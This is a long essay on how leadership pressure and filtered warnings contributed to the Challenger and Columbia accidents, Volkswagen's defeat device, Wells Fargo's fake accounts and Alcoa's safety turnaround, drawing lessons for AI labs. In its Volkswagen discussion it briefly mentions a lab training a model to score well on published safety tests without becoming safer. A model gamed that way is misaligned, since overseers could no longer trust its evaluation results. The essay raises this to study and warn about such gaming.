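Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening "the roles kind of switched", and the engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail. They couldn't, because it had never failed before. When the evidence is unclear, whoever has to prove the case usually loses. In the Thursday case, the AI lab has run half of its cyberattack tests. The missing results count in favor of release if the testers must show that the model is dangerous, but against it if the product team must show that it is safe. A chief executive who asks whether the remaining tests are really necessary has put the burden of proof on the testers, perhaps without meaning to.

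NASA did much the same thing on the morning of the launch. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, warned that it could not assure NASA that flying was safe. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, heard this and went ahead. The commission thought Rockwell's wording too vague to count as an objection, but it also criticized NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident.

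Mulloy had a point, though, because a limit of 53°F might have kept the shuttle on the ground for much of the winter. Nobody can prove that a rocket is perfectly safe, so an organization that demands proof of safety also has to decide how much risk it will accept. People at NASA did not agree on how large the risk was.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39% if the engineers' figure is right and about one in a million if management's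 is.

The engineers did not all agree either. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman thought managers took comfort from the wrong facts. For example, they claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring by only a third of its radius. Feynman pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks.

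### What the decision-makers never heard

NASA's launch reviews had four levels, with contractors at the bottom, then project managers such as Mulloy, then Aldrich, and finally Jesse Moore at headquarters. In February 1985, after the coldest flight, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. It included a warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. Briefings had to get shorter at higher levels, which reviewed the entire shuttle, and by the time the issue reached headquarters it filled one chart. That chart left out temperature, the fact that would matter most a year later.

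The Thiokol engineers' opposition to the launch became Thiokol's recommendation to launch after passing through only two or three people. On the night of the teleconference, Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. He and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but according to the Rogers Commission they apparently didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the O-ring question should be decided at his own level and that Thiokol had settled it. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then resolved it. He saw no reason to pass this on.

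Rogers later asked Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of Kennedy Space Center whether they had known that Thiokol objected. None of them had, so they never got the chance to decide whether to delay. The launch director was certain that NASA would have waited for 53°F, though he said this after the disaster. Filtering was only part of the explanation, however. Headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the briefing also included the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying.

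### Columbia's foam strike

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers discovered the strike the next day, when they reviewed film of the launch.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for more than twenty years, even though the original design rules prohibited it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large chunk of foam came off the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia, and dented a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have obliged managers to resolve it before the next launch. Managers declined, for the first time after a known foam loss of this kind. They asked for a study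 instead and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

The board connected that decision to the International Space Station, which was over budget and behind schedule. To win back the support of the White House and Congress, NASA had promised to launch a section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004, which by late 2002 meant ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date, and more than half the slides in the administrator's monthly briefings were typically about how many days of slack remained. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many employees worried about safety, and the board sided with the employees. The schedule affected Columbia even though it wasn't going to the station, because stopping to fix the foam would have delayed the station flights.

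Engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. According to Spaceflight Now, they made three requests. The first went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to arrange such pictures. The other two came from the team analyzing the strike, whose co-leader, Rodney Rocha, asked in an email whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Hale and another manager contacted the Defense Department on January 22. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers running the mission, heard about it and asked colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures, but she did not ask the team that wanted them. Nobody said they had one, and NASA withdrew the request that day.

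The engineers now had to show that the pictures were mandatory. That required evidence of serious damage, which they could hardly get without the pictures. Rocha drafted a protest that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers.

The meetings also discouraged bad news. On January 21, Ham had told the mission managers that they couldn't do much about damage anyway. Three days later, a manager summarized the engineers' analysis, which predicted some heat damage but no burn-through. Ham restated this as no safety-of-flight issue, and the meeting moved on. Anyone who disagreed would have had to contradict the chair without any pictures to support them. Reinartz's question at the end of the Challenger teleconference had a similar effect, since it came after Thiokol's managers had already announced the company's position. A leader who wants to hear doubts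 would do better to ask, "What would change your mind?" or to call on the engineers by name.

During the flight, Ham looked up NASA's reasons for continuing to launch after the October foam loss and called them "lousy" in an email, so she was not simply complacent. Columbia broke apart over Texas on February 1, after hot gas entered the wing through the hole. The board thought NASA might have been able to save the crew if it had discovered the damage early.

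### Did the managers break the rules?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer and that Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers were following NASA's rules, not knowingly gambling with lives to keep a schedule. Those rules had gradually come to allow damage that the designers had never intended, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. It resembles Schein's account of how repeated success turns an opinion into an assumption.

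The commission's own evidence partly supports Vaughan. Waivers were a normal procedure, and no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint. Engineers had also helped make the damage seem normal. Seven weeks before the accident, McDonald himself signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol hadn't solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had prepared the request, told the Rogers Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it"; Marshall had wanted old problems closed.

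But it isn't clear that the managers followed every rule. Aldrich testified that NASA required Marshall to report critical problems to him. McDonald believed that Thiokol had never qualified the boosters below 40°F, while Mulloy said that this limit applied only to the fuel, which stays warm for days. Most importantly, Lund said that the demand for proof that the boosters would fail was the opposite of normal practice. Vaughan's account therefore seems to better explain why NASA flew with damaged seals for four years, and the commission's why Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour.

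Columbia strengthens Vaughan's case, because different managers made similar mistakes about a different part seventeen years after Challenger. If the fault had lain mainly with Mulloy and a few colleagues, replacing them should have fixed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA's leaders were still responsible, since they set the Node 2 date and decided which problems had to go up the hierarchy. Some former employees of AI labs say they were fired, but firings were not why either warning at NASA failed. A lab could protect everyone who speaks up and still make the same mistake if its rules treat an unanswered question as settled.

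Both inquiries took place after a disaster, when it was easy to pick out the correct warnings. Flights that go well despite engineers' objections do not lead to such inquiries, so these cases cannot show how often such objections are right.

### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and heaters, and created a safety office at headquarters. For a while its managers were more alert. On the second flight after the accident, in December 1988, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and the next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a tile and survived partly because a thick metal plate happened to be underneath. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this response with the one in 2003, when managers faced a similar strike and did not ask for an inspection or pictures.

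After Columbia, NASA removed the foam ramp that had broken off, gave crews a long boom for inspecting the heat shield, and set up an engineering center that could investigate problems independently of the shuttle program. The next flight, in 2005, shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank, and NASA grounded the shuttles again for a year. When it was ready to resume, its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the launch. The engineers' side was overruled again, but this time the person making the decision, administrator Michael Griffin, had heard the objections directly from the people who held them. He approved the launch partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight went well.

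NASA's leadership problems continued after the shuttle program. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew toward the space station. NASA published a report on the flight in February 2026, summarized by Michigan Public (2026), and put the flight in the same mishap class as Challenger and Columbia. The investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure and thought Starliner should not have flown with a crew when it did, Scientific American reported. Isaacman may have been biased, since he was criticizing his predecessors' decisions and had flown to space twice with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.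 But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took over, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*.

NASA had therefore partly repeated the pattern by launching a crew on Starliner despite weaknesses known from its uncrewed test flights. Unlike Columbia's managers, however, Starliner's managers spent months studying the problem after the thrusters failed. They sent the capsule home empty and brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX vehicle nine months after their launch. Starliner landed safely, so the crew might well have survived the trip, but NASA could not have been sure of that when it decided.

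## How did pressure from the top lead to fraud at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo?

NASA's managers seem to have believed their shuttles were safe to fly, but Volkswagen's engineers knew their diesel cars broke American law, and bankers at Wells Fargo knew customers had never asked for some of the accounts they opened. Both companies were pursuing ambitious goals, and people usually blame both scandals on pressure from the top. Pressure can lead to fraud in at least three ways, and each needs its own evidence. A leader can order people to cheat, set a goal they can meet only by cheating, or punish those who say they can't meet it.

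### The defeat device

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where it badly wanted to sell more diesel cars. The country had just tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. The managers in charge of the engine realized that they couldn't design one that would both meet the new limit and attract enough buyers, according to a statement of facts drawn up with the US Department of Justice. Volkswagen accepted the statement when it agreed to plead guilty in January 2017. The conflict it admitted to was between the law and what customers wanted, though many accounts of the scandal add a tight budget and schedule.

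American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and ran the emissions controls properly during the test. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Under US law, such software is a defeat device.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated on tests of a larger engine that cleaned its exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. The software used less AdBlue on the road than in tests. Using more would have required a bigger tank, which would have shrunk the trunk, and more frequent service visits. Audi could apparently have built a cleaner car, but thought it would be harder to sell.

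### How knowledge spread at Volkswagen

Some engineers objected from the start. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the software, which Volkswagen had borrowed from Audi, existed purely to beat the test and absolutely must not go into the American cars. That fall, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November, the head decided to go ahead and told the attendees, in effect, not to get caught.

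More managers became involved as further problems arose. In October 2007, after a contentious meeting, the next head of engine development also approved the project. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and putting too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to the new head of engine development and to a senior manager responsible for quality and product safety. Each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the software.

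The engineers then made the software better at cheating. The cars now started in road mode and used the angle of the steering wheel to detect a test, since drivers don't turn the wheel when a car is being tested on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked for a decision, and the head of engine development approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars during maintenance and told their owners that the update was an improvement.

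In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that a West Virginia University study had found two Volkswagens emitting up to about 40 times the limit on the road. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave California's regulators false explanations while appearing to cooperate. Managers approved a script for a meeting on August 19, 2015, but one employee disobeyed it and revealed that the cars behaved differently in tests than on the road. Over the next few weeks, other employees destroyed documents to protect the company and themselves.

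Volkswagen's engineers could speak up, and several did so more than once, but managers heard their objections and approved the software anyway. Each manager who did this then had a reason to hide the software, so the objections increased the number of people who wanted it kept secret.

### Who has answered for it?

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. IAV, an engineering contractor, admitted to conspiracy and accepted a $35 million fine in its *Plea Agreement* with the department, although prosecutors considered IAV's role minor.

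In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. According to *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025), the former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics two years and seven months. The other two, including the most senior, received suspended sentences. Volkswagen estimated the scandal's total cost at more than €30 billion.

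The verdict is not final. The four men have appealed and regard themselves as scapegoats, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The last of five major trials in Braunschweig opened on November 24, 2026. Among other things, prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

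Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, may never face a verdict. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation, and alleged that he knew about the software by May 2014, eight years after the cheating began. He denies responsibility. The court provisionally ended his trial in July 2025 because of his health (The Week, *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*, 2025). It had not resumed the trial by November 2026.

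### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's branches from 2007 as head of a division called the Community Bank. The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, to existing customers. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned and approved, Tolstedt's team kept raising the sales goals. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

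The goals became harder to meet honestly because each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including the useless ones. Suppose a branch's customers want 900 new accounts a year, and its bankers open another 100 that nobody needs. If each year's goal is 10% higher than the previous year's sales, the branch has to open 200 useless accounts in the second year and 310 in the third.

Wells Fargo employees could see how they ranked. Managers received daily and monthly sales rankings called Motivator reports, and scorecards for employees and managers changed every day. In a campaign called Jump into January, the bank raised daily targets for the month. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report their sales.

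Tolstedt also rewarded the managers who pushed hardest for sales. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the regional rankings within two years, partly by having managers call branches several times a day. Witnesses said that Conboy or her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they didn't need. Tolstedt held her up as a model, and regional leaders traveled to study her methods. By Schein's account of how leaders teach, this clearly showed other managers what Tolstedt wanted from them.

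Some bankers opened accounts without the customer's permission. Others moved customers' money into new accounts so that those accounts would look active and count toward the goal. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Outside consultants identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorized. After a wider review in 2017, the bank raised its estimate to about 3.5 million accounts of all kinds.

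The link between Wells Fargo's sales goals and the misconduct is well supported but not proven. The share of new accounts that received a meaningful amount of money fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the goals had eased. But the bank also began policing sales more closely in 2013, so either change could explain the recovery. January is a better test because the targets rose for one month while the branches and products stayed the same. In every year from 2008, the share was lower in January than in an average month. This may be because customers have less money to deposit after the holidays, but almost all witnesses agreed that the January campaign had come to encourage bad behavior.

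### Why executives blamed individuals

The bank's leaders had plenty of warning. An internal investigator reported in 2004 that cases of employees gaming their sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Also in 2004, Tolstedt wrote in an email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, that rewarding bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble".

Yet the division usually fired the people it caught and left the goals in place. In November 2013, after the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices, Stumpf asked how many employees the bank had fired over the practices and learned that it was about 1% of the division's workforce a year. Stumpf and Tolstedt took this as good news, because it seemed to show that the other 99% were honest. The division's head of strategic planning found the figure astonishingly low.

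Wells Fargo's leaders had confused the number of employees caught cheating with the number who cheated. If investigators caught one cheat in five, firing 1% of employees would mean that 5% were cheating. The bank also fired another 1% each year, which suggests that something was causing more employees to cheat. Between 30% and 41% of employees left the division each year, so the misconduct continued after most of the people who started it had left.

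Regional leaders told Tolstedt's team that the goals were causing the trouble. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, was among the most outspoken. Senior managers mostly treated these complaints as excuses for poor management or attempts to negotiate an easier goal. They had some reason to be suspicious, since managers who want an easy bonus also say the goal is too high. But they could have checked the complaints against the bank's own data, which showed that the quality of the accounts was getting worse.

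### What the board knew

Management first listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" for the board in February 2014. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of firings across the division. The committee received a presentation that listed 230 firings, less than a fifth of the 1,327 in 2014 alone. The directors found that Tolstedt and her group's risk officer had kept the total from them. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice.

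Wells Fargo's directors say they learned only in September 2016, from settlements with regulators, that the bank had fired about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. But the board's audit committee had received accurate figures that May, showing 2,287 firings in 2014 and 2015. The board therefore had good reason to suspect the scale of the problem about four months before it abolished the sales goals.

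The settlements cost the bank $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017). The board also took back or canceled more than $180 million in executives' pay, according to Wells Fargo, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, and in 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

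### Which of the three routes did each company take?

The table compares the evidence for each route.

| Route | Volkswagen | Wells Fargo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order to cheat | Proved for senior managers below the management board; unproved for the chief executive | Employees often accused branch managers; little evidence higher up |
| A goal that people can meet only by cheating | Admitted by the company | Well supported for many branches, though others met their goals |
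| Punishment of those who say it can't be met | Managers overruled objections, but the statement of facts describes no punishment | Staff feared punishment for missing goals, and senior leaders feared disagreeing with Tolstedt |

At Wells Fargo, investigators read 1,341 records about employees who had left because of sales misconduct. Employees accused a district manager, one level above the branch, of explicitly directing the misconduct in only nine of them. The records were not a random sample, and managers can imply an order without giving one, but the records suggest that most of the pressure came through sales goals. Employees seldom mentioned bonuses as their motive, though they may have preferred to blame their bosses.

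The third route is the hardest to prove at either company. Witnesses said that some Wells Fargo employees lost their jobs for missing sales goals, but the investigators didn't establish how many. Losing a job for missing a goal is also different from losing it for arguing that nobody can meet the goal. Stevens complained about the goals in 2012 and was still running the West Coast at the end of 2014. Being ignored may discourage people almost as effectively as being punished, but it isn't evidence that the company punished people for objecting.

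### Other explanations

A few dishonest employees don't explain the fraud at either company. At Volkswagen, four people who ran the same department at different times between 2005 and 2015 all knew about the software. The explanation fits Wells Fargo even less, since the bank fired thousands of people. Volkswagen's top executives may still have known nothing until late, and the fraud may have begun with middle managers. If so, the executives still set the goal of selling diesels in America and failed to ask how the engineers had met it.

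Wells Fargo's directors also blamed decentralization. The company told its divisions to "run it like you own it", and each division's risk managers answered mainly to the head of the business they were supposed to check. The bank's chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. Decentralization explains why nobody stopped the misconduct sooner, but not why bankers started it. It was also a leadership choice, and Stumpf championed it. Local managers also mattered, since California and Arizona had far more suspect accounts per employee than other states under the same national system.

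Weak regulation gave both companies an opportunity to commit fraud. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew the test in advance, and an AI lab could similarly train a model to do well on published safety tests without making it safer. At Wells Fargo, a newspaper exposed the problem almost three years before the federal settlements. But a predictable test doesn't give anyone a reason to cheat. Regulators also ended Volkswagen's fraud by asking increasingly specific questions and threatening to block its 2016 models.

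The main accounts of both scandals may also understate how much the people at the very top were to blame. Volkswagen's management board authorized the guilty plea, and the accompanying statement of facts uses "supervisors" only for people below that board. The California State Assembly pointed out that Wells Fargo's "independent" directors included everyone on the board except the bank's president, so the board was investigating itself. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the board had largely ignored its own central role. The directors did admit that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

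Tone at the top therefore explains Wells Fargo better than Volkswagen. Stumpf and Tolstedt defended the sales goals for years after people told them about the damage, while nobody has proved that Winterkorn did anything comparable. As with the shuttle accidents, inquiries like these happen only after failures, so neither case shows how often hard goals lead to fraud.

### Impossible targets at an AI lab

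Suppose an AI lab's chief executive insists on releasing a model on Thursday and on finishing every cyberattack test first. The team needs ten more days, so it can't honestly do both, but it could shorten the list of tests or report an unclear result as clear. If the chief executive hears about the ten days and repeats the demand, the testers may conclude that the chief executive would prefer a false report to a late one, even if the demand was only meant to encourage them.

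Leaders who set an impossible target can also treat reports of success as a warning. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 50% chance of finishing their tests on time. The chance that all ten honestly finish on time is only about one in a thousand. A chief executive who hears that all ten have finished should be suspicious, and could ask someone outside the teams to check which tests they ran. Asking beforehand which teams expect to miss the deadline would take less work, as long as the chief executive is willing to move it.

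This comparison has an important limit, because both companies deceived people deliberately. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software to recognize emissions tests. A tester at an AI lab who stops halfway may sincerely believe that the remaining tests would add nothing, as NASA's managers believed that the second O-ring would hold. A rule against lying won't prevent an honest mistake, and the mistake leaves no destroyed documents as evidence. An outside check on which tests the team finished would catch both deliberate deception and honest mistakes.

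## Did a new chief executive make Alcoa safer?

Paul O'Neill took over Alcoa, the American aluminum company, on June 15, 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O'Neill Is Named Alcoa Chairman*, and was chief executive until 1999. He set a goal that nobody should ever get hurt at work, which sounded as impossible as the goals that helped cause the frauds at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. Alcoa's recorded injury rate fell by about 90%. His time there is "now the stuff of legend", Wagner wrote in *Safety Case Study*, but some of the legend is wrong. O'Neill probably did make Alcoa safer, but the evidence that safety made the company richer is much weaker.

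### What O'Neill changed

Alcoa's board recruited O'Neill to restore the company's financial health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O'Neill Couldn't Stay Out of Hot Water*. In October 1987 he told investors that he wanted to talk about worker safety instead and was aiming for zero injuries. In the version of the speech that circulates today, O'Neill's *Safety will be an indicator that we're making progress*, he also said that Alcoa's safety record was already better than that of the general workforce.

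Retellings often leave out evidence that Alcoa was already relatively safe when Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency OSHA, wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) that Alcoa was struggling with safety when O'Neill arrived. But Bill O'Rourke, who later ran safety at Alcoa, described its 1987 injury rate as "about the best in manufacturing" in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012). O'Neill put the company in roughly the best 20% in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017).

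Alcoa had tried formal safety measures before O'Neill took over. According to O'Rourke, it hired its first head of safety in the 1970s, had its top 12 officers sign a safety policy, and trained everyone, but safety didn't improve much. O'Neill changed what managers had to do every day. When an injury kept someone off work anywhere in the world, the plant manager had to tell him within 24 hours who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it. At a monthly meeting, he asked his senior managers what they thought of an injury from the day before. They hadn't heard about it, so he added them to the list of people to be called after an injury.

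The heads of 26 business units also had to phone O'Neill personally about each such injury, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001). He wanted them to ask themselves why they had to keep making a call they hated. He expected managers to fix hazards the same day rather than put them in next year's budget, and he gave workers his home phone number in case a manager didn't.

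In 1988 Alcoa began building a computer system to show every employee current injury data. Managers used it to share lessons, and O'Neill aimed to find the cause of an injury and apply the remedy at similar plants worldwide within four days. When the company's lawyer worried that naming injured employees would invite lawsuits, O'Neill promised to pay any damages himself, according to EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013). Alcoa also audited its plants' safety as seriously as their accounts. A manager who failed one audit had to explain the failure to the board, and O'Rourke said that a manager who failed a second was replaced.

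### A death and a dismissal

O'Neill often told the story of an 18-year-old who had worked at Alcoa for three weeks and whose wife was pregnant. A machine jammed, and he jumped over a waist-high barrier to free it while two supervisors watched. The machine started moving again and killed him with a blow to the head. O'Neill told a roomful of executives, "We killed him," where a conventional inquiry might have blamed the worker for crossing the barrier. He thought leaders were accountable for an accident even if they weren't there, and that managers who had tears in their eyes afterward had still done nothing to prevent the next one.

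The other famous story is about a car-wiring plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico. In O'Rourke's account, carbon monoxide overcame 170 people there and the head of the business unit didn't report it. A Benedictine nun then told O'Neill at an annual meeting that Alcoa was hurting people in Mexico. O'Neill denied it, because he thought he would have heard about it within 24 hours. He sent a team to investigate, found she was right, and publicly fired the executive, a friend whose unit was the most profitable in the company.

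Workers from the plant confronted management themselves at the 1996 shareholder meeting in Pittsburgh, with help from the steelworkers' union and a group of religious shareholders, according to IndustriALL's *Histórico da campanha de sindicalização do sindicato Los Mineros na PKC*. One worker told O'Neill about the gas leak, daily wages of $6 and janitors who rationed toilet paper, according to San Antonio Current's *Free trade or slave trade*. Popular versions of the story present the nun as the only messenger. Swingle Collins, for instance, says her order heard about the leak and bought shares.

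The correction shows that O'Neill's reporting system failed because it relied on managers to pass on bad news. When one of them didn't, the workers had to travel to another country to be heard. Wages and conditions improved slightly afterward. But in 2002, after O'Neill had left, the same subsidiary fired 20 workers at two other Mexican plants who had been organizing an independent union. The company accused them of violence and an illegal work stoppage, which organizers denied.

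### How far did injuries fall?

The lost-workday rate is the number of injuries that cause missed work per 200,000 hours worked, which is about how much 100 full-time workers work in a year. In a speech reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013), O'Neill said Alcoa's rate was 1.86 in June 1987. Later figures differ by source and date. EHS Today gave 0.23 for the end of his tenure, Alcoa reported 0.18 for 2000, the year he left the company, and O'Neill cited 0.14 for February 2001. All are at least 87% below the starting rate. The rate kept falling under his successors, to 0.082 in September 2013.

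The table combines figures from the sustainability reports that Alcoa published for 2002 to 2004. The deaths include contractors.

| Year | Lost-workday rate | Lost-workday injuries | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 0.18 | 367 | 9 |
| 2001 | 0.16 | 417 | 1 |
| 2002 | 0.15 | 212 | 2 |
| 2003 | 0.12 | 223 | 4 |
| 2004 | 0.09 | 116 | 3 |

In 2001 the rate fell even though the number of injuries rose. Alcoa told its shareholders that the 2001 rate left out recent acquisitions, which probably explains the difference. Dividing all 417 injuries by the company's 129,000 employees gives a rate of about 0.32 per 100 employees, twice the published figure but still far below 1.86.

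### Did O'Neill cause the fall?

American workplaces in general also became safer. O'Neill put the national rate at 5.0 in 1987, and Alcoa put the industry average at 2.0 in 2000, a fall of 60%. A 60% fall would have taken Alcoa's rate from 1.86 to about 0.74, but it fell much further, to 0.18. The two national figures may not measure the same thing, however. If the 5.0 also counted workers who had been moved to lighter duties, the national rate fell by less than 60%, and Alcoa beat the trend by even more.

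The timing also suggests that O'Neill made Alcoa safer. National injury rates rose by 13% over six years in the 1980s and began to fall only in 1992, according to the Boston Fed. In a press release, Alcoa (2003) reported a lost-workday rate of 0.121, 85% better than in 1992, which implies a 1992 rate of about 0.8. If so, Alcoa cut its rate by more than half in O'Neill's first five years, before the national decline began. The 1992 estimate is shaky, because Alcoa also claimed nearly 600 fewer injuries than in 1992, which would suggest a higher rate for that year.

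Acquisitions could have moved the rate in either direction. Alcoa's workforce grew from 72,000 in 1996 to 142,000 in 2000, mostly because it bought other companies. Some of the plants it bought were probably more dangerous than its own. But assembling car wiring is safer than handling molten metal, and a company that adds safer work lowers its average rate without making any job safer. For example, if a company's smelters have a rate of 2.0 and it buys assembly plants with the same number of workers and a rate of 0.5, its overall rate drops to 1.25.

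Newer machines may also have helped, by keeping people away from hot metal and moving parts. Nobody seems to have separated their effect from that of O'Neill's management. Some of their effect would be due to him anyway, since he insisted on paying for repairs at once.

Alcoa's injury rate was already low when O'Neill arrived, which makes the improvement more impressive in one way. A company tends to improve by luck after an unusually bad year, and Alcoa hadn't just had one. But the low rate also limits how widely the lesson applies, because O'Neill inherited competent safety staff and a company that had long taken some care. The same methods might work less well at a company with neither.

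### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

Managers can lower the reported injury rate by hiding injuries. Several years after O'Neill left, the general manager of an Alcoa plant in Australia told the safety manager not to report all incidents, because they would look bad. The safety manager called the company's anonymous hotline, and an investigator found 52 unreported incidents, four of them serious enough that Alcoa's rules required recording them. The general manager was a rising star with excellent results, and his superiors asked O'Rourke whether they had to fire him. O'Rourke replied that the manager had already fired himself and that "now 60,000 Alcoa employees are watching the two of you", and the manager lost his job.

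The Australian manager hid the incidents because he knew how much Alcoa cared about safety. A bonus tied to the injury rate would have given him another reason. O'Neill's system had some protection against concealment, since auditors checked plants' injury records. O'Neill also counted contractors' injuries and applied American recording rules worldwide, which raised the reported rates at some foreign plants.

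A company can also lower its lost-workday rate honestly, without preventing any injuries, by giving hurt employees lighter work instead of sending them home. O'Neill later called this a "wonderful dodge" when hospitals gave desk work to nurses with bad backs. Something similar may have made Alcoa's record look better. By the company's own figures, the lost-workday rate it advertised was 9% of the US industry average in 2000, but its rate for all recordable injuries was 32% of the average (2.89 against 9.0). The difference could also mean that Alcoa's injuries were milder.

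None of this is likely to fully explain a fall of around 90%. O'Neill's leadership probably prevented many injuries, but fewer than the lost-workday rate suggests.

### Did safety raise Alcoa's profits?

Michaels argues that managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process to eliminate injuries, and that doing so also cut costs and improved quality. This is plausible because the jammed machine that killed the 18-year-old had also stopped production.

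O'Neill said that Alcoa's market value grew from $4 billion to $36 billion while he was there. EHS Today reported growth from $3 billion to $27.5 billion. Both are roughly ninefold increases, but American share prices about quadrupled over the same period, and Alcoa became much larger by buying competitors. Alcoa attributed its record profit in 2000 to acquisitions, higher aluminum prices and operating improvements. It had also met a target of cutting $1.1 billion in costs. Four years earlier, it had announced 2,900 firings as part of a plan to save $300 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).

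Safety may have contributed to Alcoa's operating improvements, but O'Neill told his finance staff that he would fire anyone who tried to calculate how much it saved the company. He didn't want workers to see safety as a scheme to save money. This probably made him more believable, but it also left the claim that safety increased profits without its best evidence.

Alcoa reported to regulators that its net income fell from $1,484 million in 2000 to $420 million in 2002, but its lost-workday rate improved each year. Those two bad years show that aluminum prices and the economy could easily outweigh any financial benefit from better safety, though they don't rule out a long-term benefit.

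### What an AI lab would lack

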